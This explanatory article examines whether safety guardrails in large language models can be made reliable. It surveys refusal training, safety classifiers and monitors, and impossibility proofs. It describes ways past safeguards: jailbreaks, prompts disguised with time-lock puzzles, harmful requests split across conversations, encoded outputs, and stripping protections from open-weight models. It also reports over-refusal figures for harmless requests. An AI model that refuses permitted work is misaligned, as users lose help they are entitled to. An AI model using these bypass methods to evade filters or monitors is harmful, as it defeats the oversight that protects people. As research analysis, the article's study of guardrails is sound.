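# Can safety guardrails be reliably built into large language models?

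## What guardrails are and what it means to call them unworkable

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A guardrail, or safeguard, is any measure a developer takes to stop a model from producing harmful output, such as instructions for building a weapon. Some guardrails are part of the model's training, and others are separate programs or company procedures. All the leading developers use them, but researchers keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should have blocked. Critics and companies have called guardrails, or laws that require them, unworkable, but they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

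### Why nobody can type the rule in

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, explains that such models learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time the model makes a mistake.

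In ordinary software, programmers can write a rule directly into the code. A bank's program can refuse any withdrawal larger than the balance, because both are numbers and one line of code can compare them. A language model has no line of code that deals with poisons, because it uses the same arithmetic to produce a recipe for ricin as it does for pancakes.

Developers can and do add rules outside the model. In an October 2025 overview of its safety work, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, mentions blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. These tools work when the target is an exact string or an exact file, but harmful requests can rarely be identified that way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in national plans against biological threats. The same answer could serve a student,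 a health official or someone planning an attack, and a list of forbidden words would block all three or none. Developers can also write the rule in plain English and place it ahead of the user's message, but the model processes it as more text, so it makes a refusal more likely without guaranteeing one.

The randomness adds another difficulty. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, describe their system for valuing companies the way a well-known finance professor does. The professor gives the same figure when asked twice about the same company on the same day, but the system's valuations vary, with about two-thirds falling within roughly 7% of their average. Dhar and Sedoc worked hard to reduce this variation but could not eliminate it.

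### Where the safeguards sit

Developers cannot write the rule down, so they try to influence the model's behaviour through its training data, refusal training, safety classifiers and account monitoring.

The earliest guardrails apply to the training data, where a developer removes harmful text before the model processes it. Most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information, but leaves filters for individual harms to future work. A more ambitious experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed biology text that could be used for both medicine and weapons. The resulting models kept their general abilities, knew little about the dangerous topics, and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further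 training meant to undo the protection.

Filters make errors, especially across languages, and discarding a whole document over a few bad passages wastes good text. Filtering also works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours such as fraud. A model that can write a courteous business letter can also write a dishonest one, and no developer will remove business letters from the training data to prevent that.

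Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline. A New York Times article from May 2026, which The Star ran as *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, says that companies usually show the system thousands of requests it should not answer, and the system learns to recognise others like them. Beam's developers did this on a separate copy of their model, using worked examples and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. A final model then learned from both the safety-trained copy and one trained for ability. Refusal training produces a strong tendency to decline, which extends to new requests only as far as the model generalises. Developers can also train against known jailbreaks, but this requires examples of the failure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result a game of cat and mouse.

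A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) cites Meta's Llama Guard, an early example, as a control that does not rely on the main model to refuse. Newer arrangements have several stages. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models use a fast classifier to flag any conversation that touches on biology or cyberattacks, and a slower model then checks the flagged answer against OpenAI's policy. NeuralTrust says two of the models also have a classifier that monitors the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause the answer for a check.

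Account monitoring is the slowest safeguard. The company looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests and bans customers who break its terms. The Star reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, discovered in this way that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using its model against roughly 30 companies and government agencies. According to the same article, monitoring is weakened by the enormous volume of traffic and by companies' reluctance to shut out legitimate customers. Detection can also come after the damage is done. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) cites a report of 10 September 2026 in which Anthropic described people who had repeatedly got past its safeguards and often carried out what they intended.

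Classifiers and account monitoring work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, alter them, and run the model without either safeguard.

### Two ways to be wrong

A safeguard can fail by letting harmful output through or by blocking something harmless. Engineers call a wrongly blocked request or answer a false positive. For harmful output, they often report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards in a given test. They can easily eliminate either error alone by making a model refuse everything, which prevents harmful output, or refuse nothing, which prevents false positives.

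A classifier gives each request a score and blocks everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, most of the blocked requests can be harmless even when the classifier seldom makes mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It would block 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless, and ten harmful requests would still get through.

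*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares 21 models and finds almost no correlation between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones (r = −0.032, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off). Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with only 0.30% of harmful requests but refused 11.12% of harmless ones. Other models refused less and complied more, and some did worse than another model on both measures. Frequent refusal of harmless requests is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, and a developer can sometimes reduce one error without increasing the other. Within a single system, however, moving the refusal threshold still reduces one error at the expense of the other.

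### Three claims behind one word

In its weakest sense, "unworkable" means that no guardrail can be perfect, which hardly anyone disputes. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who runs the AI security company Gray Swan AI, told The New York Times that "everyone in the field recognises that guardrails remain a challenge." He added that determined people can get past guardrails, sometimes without much effort. Anthropic acknowledged in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that perfect resistance is probably out of reach for every developer today, and mathematical proofs from the same year support this.

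The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes the strongest claim that guardrails are unworkable, in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He compares a model that has learned to tell the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until a certain date and then lie. Every test before that date gives the same result for both, so no amount of testing can establish which one a developer has built. The logic is sound, but it applies equally to bridges, medicines and employees. It shows that testing can't provide certainty, but people can still measure how often a given safeguard fails.

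A different claim is that developers cannot meet a particular legal standard. Joel Kaplan of Meta made this claim in February 2025 when he called the European Union's planned code of practice for AI models "unworkable and infeasible", according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (2025). His complaints concerned legal uncertainty, hurdles for open models and demands beyond those of the EU's own AI law, not jailbreaks. US trade groups have raised similar objections to a California bill on chatbots and children.

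People outside the industry make the claim too. In 2026, a writer at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argued against approving models the way the US government approves drugs. The writer's reason was that a drug has fixed chemistry and bounded risks, while a model faces a nearly infinite range of inputs. This is a serious objection to laws that require proof of safety before release, but a much weaker one to laws that require reasonable precautions or published test results.

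The strongest claim is that guardrails are so weak that effort should go elsewhere. Arvan would rely on police, military and social practices that deter bad behaviour, as societies do with people. Dhar and Sedoc consider hard guarantees from the technology "practically impossible" and want governments to regulate its uses instead. But for companion chatbots they suggest age checks, limits on the relationship and detection of users at risk. Such detection would need something very like a safety classifier, so their alternative still depends partly on guardrails.

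Companies do not agree on any one of these claims. Meta refused to sign the European code, but OpenAI said it would sign and regarded the code as a workable way to meet EU rules, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The French developer Mistral asked for a two-year delay to the AI law but later signed the code. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic also signed. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, found that Google DeepMind and Anthropic were arguing for industry-led standards with government oversight. Companies can support rules in general while resisting particular ones.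 Also in September 2026, McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to shape state rules on chatbots to exempt some of their key products.

The opposing view to all three claims is that imperfect safeguards, in combination, work well enough to be worth requiring. This approach, called defence in depth, combines safeguards so that if one fails, others may still work. "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others," an Anthropic spokesperson told The New York Times. An earlier update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise concluded that combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring strengthens protection. In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. The company has since relied more heavily on its safeguards. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for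 GPT-6 Astra announces the broad release of its first model to reach the company's Critical level of cyber capability, with stronger protections around it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) goes further and calls for legal duties rather than voluntary commitments.

How much an added safeguard helps depends on whether it misses the same requests as the others. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful requests will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same requests. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. All seven caught requests the model would have refused anyway more often than requests it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Karne also tested pairs that blocked a request if either monitor flagged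 it, and none beat the best single monitor when held to the same 1% false-positive rate. These were mostly publicly available tools, not the large developers' private systems, and the weakness may be fixable, since retraining one monitor raised its catch rate on the harmful requests the model answers from 24% to 89%. Still, multiplying failure rates is justified only after checking that the failures are independent. Account monitoring has an advantage here because it uses a customer's whole history rather than the single request that got past the other layers.

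### What "reliable" can mean

"Reliable" is as ambiguous as "unworkable". It can mean that a safeguard never fails, which is what people expect of the bank's withdrawal rule. The impossibility of perfection rules out reliability only in this sense.

It can also mean that a safeguard fails at a known, low rate. Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the US Department of Homeland Security, has this in mind when he proposes judging AI as the public judges airlines: "On time and haven't had a crash in who knows how long" (quoted in Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Airliners do crash, but so rarely, and with such careful records, that people are willing to board them. The acceptable rate depends on the use. For example, Dhar and Sedoc tolerate a 7% spread in share valuations but would distrust a 30% spread.

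The comparison with airlines is imperfect because an attacker, unlike the weather, can look for weak points and try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 63% chance in a hundred. A failure rate that would be excellent for accidental harm can therefore be nearly worthless against a persistent attacker, unless something stops the attempts.

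In the remaining sense of the word, a safeguard is reliable if defeating it takes more effort, expense or risk than most attackers will accept. Makers of safes rate their products this way, by the minutes a skilled burglar with tools would need. Attacking a language model takes time, skill and money, and the attacker risks losing an account. How much an attack takes depends heavily on what the attacker gets in return. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour with one technique. According to NeuralTrust, OpenAI has spent more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips searching for universal jailbreaks. This kind of search is part of red-teaming, the practice of making authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards in order to find and fix weaknesses.

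The effort needed to bypass a guardrail is not a very stable measure of its strength. Some jailbreaks circulate freely on the internet, and once somebody has published one, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. The amount of effort that deters a bored teenager may also be trivial for a state's intelligence service.

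## The 2026 proofs that no guardrail can be perfect

To guarantee that a guardrail will never fail, a developer would have to prove that it works for every text a user could type or a model could write. Two papers from 2026 argue that nobody can do this in general. Both draw on mathematics from the 1930s, when Kurt Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof and Alan Turing showed that no program can answer certain yes-or-no questions in every case. Other researchers have found that guardrails are also limited by the computation that checking requires, by harmless answers that add up to something harmful, and by the data that models learn from.

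### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

In 1931 Gödel showed that any set of starting statements that is free of contradictions and rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true mathematical statements unproved. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), extended this result to guardrails in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which IEEE Security & Privacy published in May 2026.

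An organisation that runs an AI system has a policy on which prompts to block. Vassilev treats everything that enforces the policy, including filters on training data, safety classifiers and controls on who may use a tool, as a single checker. The checker, written C(T, *p*), receives a statement T and a proposed proof *p*, and returns 1 only if T is true and *p* proves it. To block a prompt, the checker would need a proof of the statement "this prompt falls under the policy". The central theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement T about the forbidden prompts for which no proposed proof *p* makes C(T, *p*) equal 1.

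The proof uses a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print a million copies of the letter "a", but printing a million random letters takes a program about as long as the letters themselves. Chaitin showed that a fixed set of rules can't prove, beyond some level, that a particular text needs a long program. Vassilev applies this to forbidden prompts in four steps:

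1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence to it.
2. Pick a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
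3. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of that statement. The text of this program is fixed except for the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. If *n* is a million, that is 20 bits. For large *n*, the search program is much shorter than *n* bits.
4. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than *n* bits would have output a prompt that no program so short can output. The search therefore never succeeds, so the checker accepts no proof of the statement even where it is true.

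These steps are sound, but they do not establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is forbidden. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "ricin". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, and the checker will fail to prove some facts about how long a program must be to print them. A one-line filter will still block every such prompt. Real classifiers also block prompts by scoring them, without proving anything.

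In its announcement of 9 June 2026, NIST nevertheless says the proof implies the strong conclusion that, however good the rules are, some prompt will get the system to ignore them. The paper's discussion of ambiguity in language supports that claim better. Vassilev gives the example of a user who asks to be shown how people break the encryption systems that banks use. The user might want history, an academic explanation or instructions for an attack, and the context may not make clear which. A finite set of rules has to sort an unlimited number of such phrasings. This is a good reason to expect failures, and the long record of jailbreaks supports it, but it does not prove that every set of rules will fail.

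His remedy does not depend on the proof either. NIST describes it as constant red-teaming to find new adversarial prompts before attackers do, continuous updates to block them, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works, so defenders can still make the search harder. The aim is to make finding a new weakness require more resources than attackers have.

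### What a perfect guard would have to do

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, published a firmer result on 5 November. They ask directly when a program can separate forbidden outputs from permitted ones, using three definitions:

- A *generator* is a program that takes a prompt and a random seed and always produces a finite text. It stands for the language model. A generator is *full* if every finite text is a possible output.
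- A *policy* is a set of forbidden outputs. All other outputs are permitted.
- A *guard* is a program that receives a prompt and an output and always answers "block" or "pass".

A guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output and *permissive* if it passes every permitted one. A guard can be sound just by blocking everything, or permissive just by passing everything. A guard with both properties is *exact*, which is what Amer and colleagues mean by a perfect guardrail.

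By their Theorem 1, an exact guard exists for a full generator if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some program can take any text and correctly determine in finite time whether the policy forbids it. If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. A sound guard then blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, and a permissive guard passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

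Half of the first claim is immediate, because a program that decides the policy can itself serve as the guard. For the other half, suppose an exact guard exists. To check whether the policy forbids a certain text, the guard also needs a prompt, and its answer is guaranteed to be correct only if the generator could produce that text in reply to that prompt. A program can find such a prompt by running the generator on every combination of prompt and seed, one after another, until the text comes out. The search must end, because a full generator can produce any text. The program then gives the guard the text and the prompt that produced it, and gets a correct answer. This procedure works for every text, so the policy is decidable.

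If a guard made only finitely many mistakes in this procedure, a programmer could list them in a table and reverse the guard's verdict on any text in the table. The corrected procedure would never be wrong, so it would decide an undecidable policy, which is impossible. The guard therefore makes infinitely many mistakes. Each update can remove some of them, but no finite number of updates will remove them all.

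The theorem holds however sophisticated the guard is, even if it is itself a language model. Amer and colleagues also show that, for an undecidable policy, any guard that makes random choices is wrong at least half the time on at least one output. If a policy forbids infinitely many outputs, no auditing program can take any guard's code and always determine whether the guard is sound, although people can prove it for particular guards.

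### Banned phrases and programs that delete files

Whether a perfect guard can exist therefore depends on the policy. A guard can perfectly enforce the rule "no output may contain the phrase *delete all files*" by reading the output once from beginning to end and tracking how much of the phrase it has matched so far. This takes about as many steps as the text has characters. The same method works for any finite list of banned phrases, and for simple patterns such as one word not immediately followed by another.

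A guard can't enforce the rule "no output may be a program that deletes files when someone runs it" by looking for certain words, because a program may contain a command to delete files and never reach it. The guard has to predict what the program will do, which runs into the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. This program would run forever if the prediction was "it will stop" and stop if the prediction was "it will run forever", so the predictor would be wrong either way.

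To connect this to deleting files, for any program M, one can write a new program that runs M in a simulation that cannot touch real files, then deletes a real file if M stops. The new program deletes a file exactly when M stops, so an exact guard for the file-deletion rule would reveal whether M stops. No program can do that for every M, so no exact guard for this rule exists. Amer and colleagues use this kind of argument, called a reduction, to prove a version of Rice's 1953 theorem. Their result covers any policy that judges programs only by the actions they perform, provided that it forbids some programs and permits others.

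The first rule is easy to enforce because it concerns what a text looks like. But it is a poor substitute for the second, because a harmful program need not contain the phrase. A guard can therefore enforce the first rule exactly and still let harmful programs through.

It is also easier to show that a program breaks the second rule than to show that it follows it. One deleted file proves a violation, but running the program for a year without incident does not show what it will do next. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves this asymmetry for a gatekeeper that reviews programs written by an AI assistant. One example is a program that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. That program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when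 the paper appeared in November 2026.

Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs designed to be difficult, and found the obstacle to be "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring about accidents but less so about jailbreaks, because attackers look for the cases that a checker gets wrong.

Gödel's work applies more directly to a rule about truth. Amer and colleagues prove that a policy forbidding every false sentence of arithmetic and no true one is undecidable. A narrower rule can be decidable, since a program can determine the truth of any statement of arithmetic that involves addition but not multiplication.

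### Watching actions instead of reading programs

A guard judges a program before it runs. Amer and colleagues contrast this with a *monitor*, which watches the program's actions as it runs and can stop it before the next one. In Theorem 2, the counterpart of Theorem 1, they prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if some program can decide which sequences of actions the policy forbids.

For deleting files, that decision is trivial, because a sequence breaks the rule if it contains a deletion. The monitor lets the program run until its next action would be to delete a file, and then stops it, so it prevents every deletion without stopping any harmless program. A monitor can therefore exactly enforce a rule that no guard can enforce by reading programs, because it does not have to predict what a program will do. For AI agents, which are models that use tools or run code to carry out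 tasks, Amer and colleagues conclude that it is better to control actions where they leave the system than to judge in advance the text that requests them.

The monitor works only if somebody lists the harmful actions beforehand and the monitor can see and stop every action. It also fails when the harm lies in a message. Suppose a program only sends an email, but the email contains a second program that deletes the recipient's files. To decide whether to let the email go, the monitor on the sender's computer has to judge a text, just as a guard does. A monitor on the recipient's computer could still stop the deletion. But when a person reads instructions for a weapon, the next action takes place outside any computer, and no software can intercept it.

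### How far the theorems reach

Theorem 1 assumes that the model could output every finite text. No deployed model can, because each has a maximum output length. This limit makes the number of possible outputs finite, so a table of all the forbidden ones would, in principle, be an exact guard.

Knowing that an exact guard exists in principle is of little use here, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of only 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take a length limit and produce the exact guard for that limit. The theorem does not rule out that a finite system has an exact guard that is easy to find and takes little compute to run.

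Vassilev claims a result for real systems with finite limits, but it again concerns program length. In one of the proof's two cases, the checker is unable to prove a false statement, which is not a mistake. His theorem therefore does not rule out the exact guards that Amer, Kinczel and Long describe for finite systems.

Time limits have a similar effect. A guard can enforce the rule "no program that deletes files within its first million steps" by running each program for a million steps. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole time limit on some programs.

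A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes may still make them rarely. Most possible texts will never appear, and a guard's errors about those have no consequence. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some guard lets nothing forbidden through and blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. For example, a guard could pass only the permitted texts in a finite collection that accounts for more than 99.9% of what the model writes. It would wrongly block fewer than one output in 1,000. Building it would require knowing which texts in the collection are permitted, and no single method can work that out for every collection. Even so, the impossibility theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate.

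An average can be misleading when some users are attackers. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least *ασλ*, where *α* is the fraction of uses that come from an attacker, *σ* is the probability that the attacker succeeds, and *λ* is the minimum loss from each success. Suppose, with invented figures, that one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 1% of those attacks succeed, and each success costs $100 million. The expected loss is then at least $100 per use, however accurate the guard is for everybody else.

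It is also unclear whether the theorems cover the rules that developers care about most. The policy "no instructions for making ricin" is about what a human reader could do with a text, but Amer and colleagues prove undecidability only for an idealised recipient who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They state that this is not a theorem about persuasion. The ricin rule may be hard to enforce mainly because it is vague, since it does not define a set of forbidden outputs until someone specifies which texts count as instructions.

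The theorems also don't prevent proofs about particular systems. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard for its outputs. They also find a class of models that would be provably aligned because of how developers built them. Similarly, no program can verify every other program, but software engineers have proved the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system.

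### What checking costs

Even if a guard exists, it may be too slow to use. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) study filters that have less computing power than the model they protect. Most real filters are like this, because a filter as large as the model would add cost and delay. The researchers prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a way of producing harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

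The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver squares a number, divides by a fixed number *n*, keeps the remainder, and repeats the process on that remainder for *t* rounds in total. In a toy version with *n* = 77, starting from 2, six rounds give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can use a shortcut. Six squarings raise 2 to the power 64, since 2⁶ = 64. Dividing 64 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and 2⁴ is 16, the same answer. Cryptographers believe that when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, anyone who doesn't know the two primes must do all *t* rounds. Extra computers would not help, since each round needs the result of the one before.

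In the proof, a harmful request is locked so that it looks like an innocent prompt, and the solution to the puzzle is the key. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. The result therefore depends on the unproved assumption that the puzzle has no fast solution. A quantum computer could solve this version quickly, but cryptographers have designed others that may resist quantum computers.

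The theorem also concerns a model that the researchers designed for the proof. In an earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) concede that this model "may exhibit contrived behavior". They argue that an outside body imposing a filter without seeing inside the model would need the filter to work for every model, so one counterexample defeats a universal guarantee. This is correct, but it doesn't establish how well filters work on the models that companies sell.

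A small experiment by Ball and colleagues gives some evidence on that point. They tested two public filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts from a standard collection. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% and ShieldGemma 79%. When they disguised the prompts in ways their theory suggested, Llama Guard 2 let through 66% to 88%, depending on the disguise, and ShieldGemma 78% to 92%. Both are small filters from 2024, with 8 billion and 2 billion parameters respectively, so these figures are a poor guide to the systems large developers run now.

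Filters that check the model's answers face a similar barrier, even if they have more computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues prove that such a filter can fail when recognising the harm takes more computation than the filter can do. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. They acknowledge that a filter is simple to build when the harm is easy to recognise in the answer itself.

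They conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability, and that government auditors should have access to models' weights. The theorem supports a narrower point, that an outside filter with much less computing power cannot be guaranteed to work for every model. It does not determine how a company should divide its budget, and it does not apply to classifiers that read a model's internal activity, such as those NeuralTrust describes in GPT-5.6.

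### Harmless pieces and poisoned data

All these results concern a guard that judges one prompt or output at a time. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a perfect guard of this kind can fail to prevent harm. A user can ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and put them together. The guard is right to allow each piece, but the user ends up with something the policy was supposed to prevent. Account monitoring can catch some of this, but not if the user spreads the requests over several accounts or different companies' models.

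The argument is weaker in practice than in theory. Every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but a user who could put the letters in the right order would already know the text. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the user must know how the pieces fit together, and that the danger must be assessed case by case. The method is much more useful to a competent attacker who wants to save time than to a novice who does not know what to ask for.

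They also prove a result for outputs of limited length. Suppose a model can write its answers in any reversible code a user requests, and the filter does not know the code. Any innocent-looking answer might then be an encoded forbidden one, so a consistent filter has to permit everything or nothing. This does not contradict the exact guards that exist for finite systems because, as Amer and colleagues explain, their own policies are fixed sets of texts, whereas here the policy depends on what the recipient can decode.

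As a remedy, Glukhov and colleagues suggest restricting a model to answers approved in advance, which makes it much less useful, or controlling which tools and data it can reach. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) instead sets a limit on how much forbidden information a user can infer from the model's answers. It includes a method based on randomising the responses that guarantees this limit, but a stricter limit makes the answers less useful.

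Another limit is statistical and arises during training. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) examines models that learn from the writing of huge numbers of unverified users, some of whom may be trying to corrupt the result. Training relies on averaging the adjustments that each user's data calls for. If the data from a small group of users calls for a very different adjustment from everyone else's, the algorithm cannot distinguish saboteurs from an honest minority. The correct average differs between the two cases, so any average the algorithm produces will be wrong in one of them.

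The possible error grows with the proportion of malicious users and with how much honest users differ from one another. For a model with a trillion parameters and one malicious user in every thousand, El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that no method can guarantee a squared error below about a million. They also find that accuracy conflicts with privacy, since a model that hides each user's contribution needs far more users than parameters to be accurate.

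These worst-case figures measure the distance between two lists of numbers, not how often a model gives harmful answers. The problem shrinks if honest users resemble one another and each supplies plenty of data. The result is a reason to doubt guarantees about models trained on unfiltered public text, but does not show that such models will behave badly.

### Writing rules as error rates

Amer and colleagues note that no guard can exactly enforce a rule that a system must "never" produce some output if the policy is undecidable and any text is possible. They recommend that rules for AI instead set a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary, and name who reviews the cases that the system gets wrong. They present this as a policy recommendation, since the mathematics cannot determine which errors are acceptable.

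The tolerated errors should include false positives. Amer and colleagues argue that blocking more outputs can also be dangerous, because a filter might withhold a warning, a remedy for a disease or a criticism of the filter itself, and users would not know what they had missed. They reject impossibility as an excuse and hold that developers remain responsible for the errors their systems make.

A rule against helping people write destructive software could, for example, have two parts, given here with invented figures. The system must refuse no more than one in 1,000 ordinary programming requests, and ten skilled testers with 1,000 hours and ordinary customer accounts must fail to obtain a working destructive program. Both parts are necessary because the refusal rate on ordinary requests is almost no guide to how the system responds to an attacker, and the testers' attacks don't measure the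 inconvenience to everybody else.

The description of the adversary has to be specific because a test only supports conclusions about attacks like those it includes. If 300 independent attempts all fail, there is 95% confidence that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 1%. That figure does not apply to an attacker with more time, more skill or a new idea, so a regulator would need to repeat the test as attackers' methods improve.

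## Open-weight models and how deep refusal training goes

When a test or an attack exposes a weakness, a company that runs its own model can update a classifier, ban a customer or take the model offline. Developers lose that control when they publish a model's weights, as Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Since users can also run the model without classifiers or account monitoring, the only safeguards left are those in the weights. For most models that means refusal training, which changes a model less than its refusals suggest.

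### How a model learns to refuse

A base model is a model trained only to predict the next token. It will continue almost any text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a harmful request is often a harmful answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two small base models and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Meta's Llama-2-7B answered harmfully 68.6% of the time and Google's Gemma-7B 85.4%. For the versions with the companies' safety training, the rates were 0% and 2.1%.

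Safety training usually begins with people writing good replies to sample requests, including refusals of harmful ones. For each token in a reply, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability the model gives to that token. It does this by minimising −Σ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎), where *x* is the request, *y*ₜ is the reply's token at position *t*, and π is the model's probability for that token given everything before it. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this sum, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability therefore have the most influence on the adjustments.

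Judging answers is easier than writing them, so developers also collect preference ratings. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, which for a harmful request is normally the refusal. A separate reward model learns from many such choices to score answers. Developers typically fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), where *r* is the score. If A scores two points higher than B, that chance is about 88%.

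In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because otherwise the model can drift into strange text that scores well but isn't useful. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the weights directly from the rated pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation.

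### A few tokens deep

None of these stages specifies how far into an answer the model's caution should extend. Qi and colleagues found that this caution mostly affects the opening. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's openings were just as predictable. When the researchers made base models without safety training start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining rarely go on to help, so safety training can get nearly all of its effect by changing the first few words.

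To test how deep refusal training goes, Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained and base models' predictions at each token position in a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the possible next tokens and grows as those probabilities differ more. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

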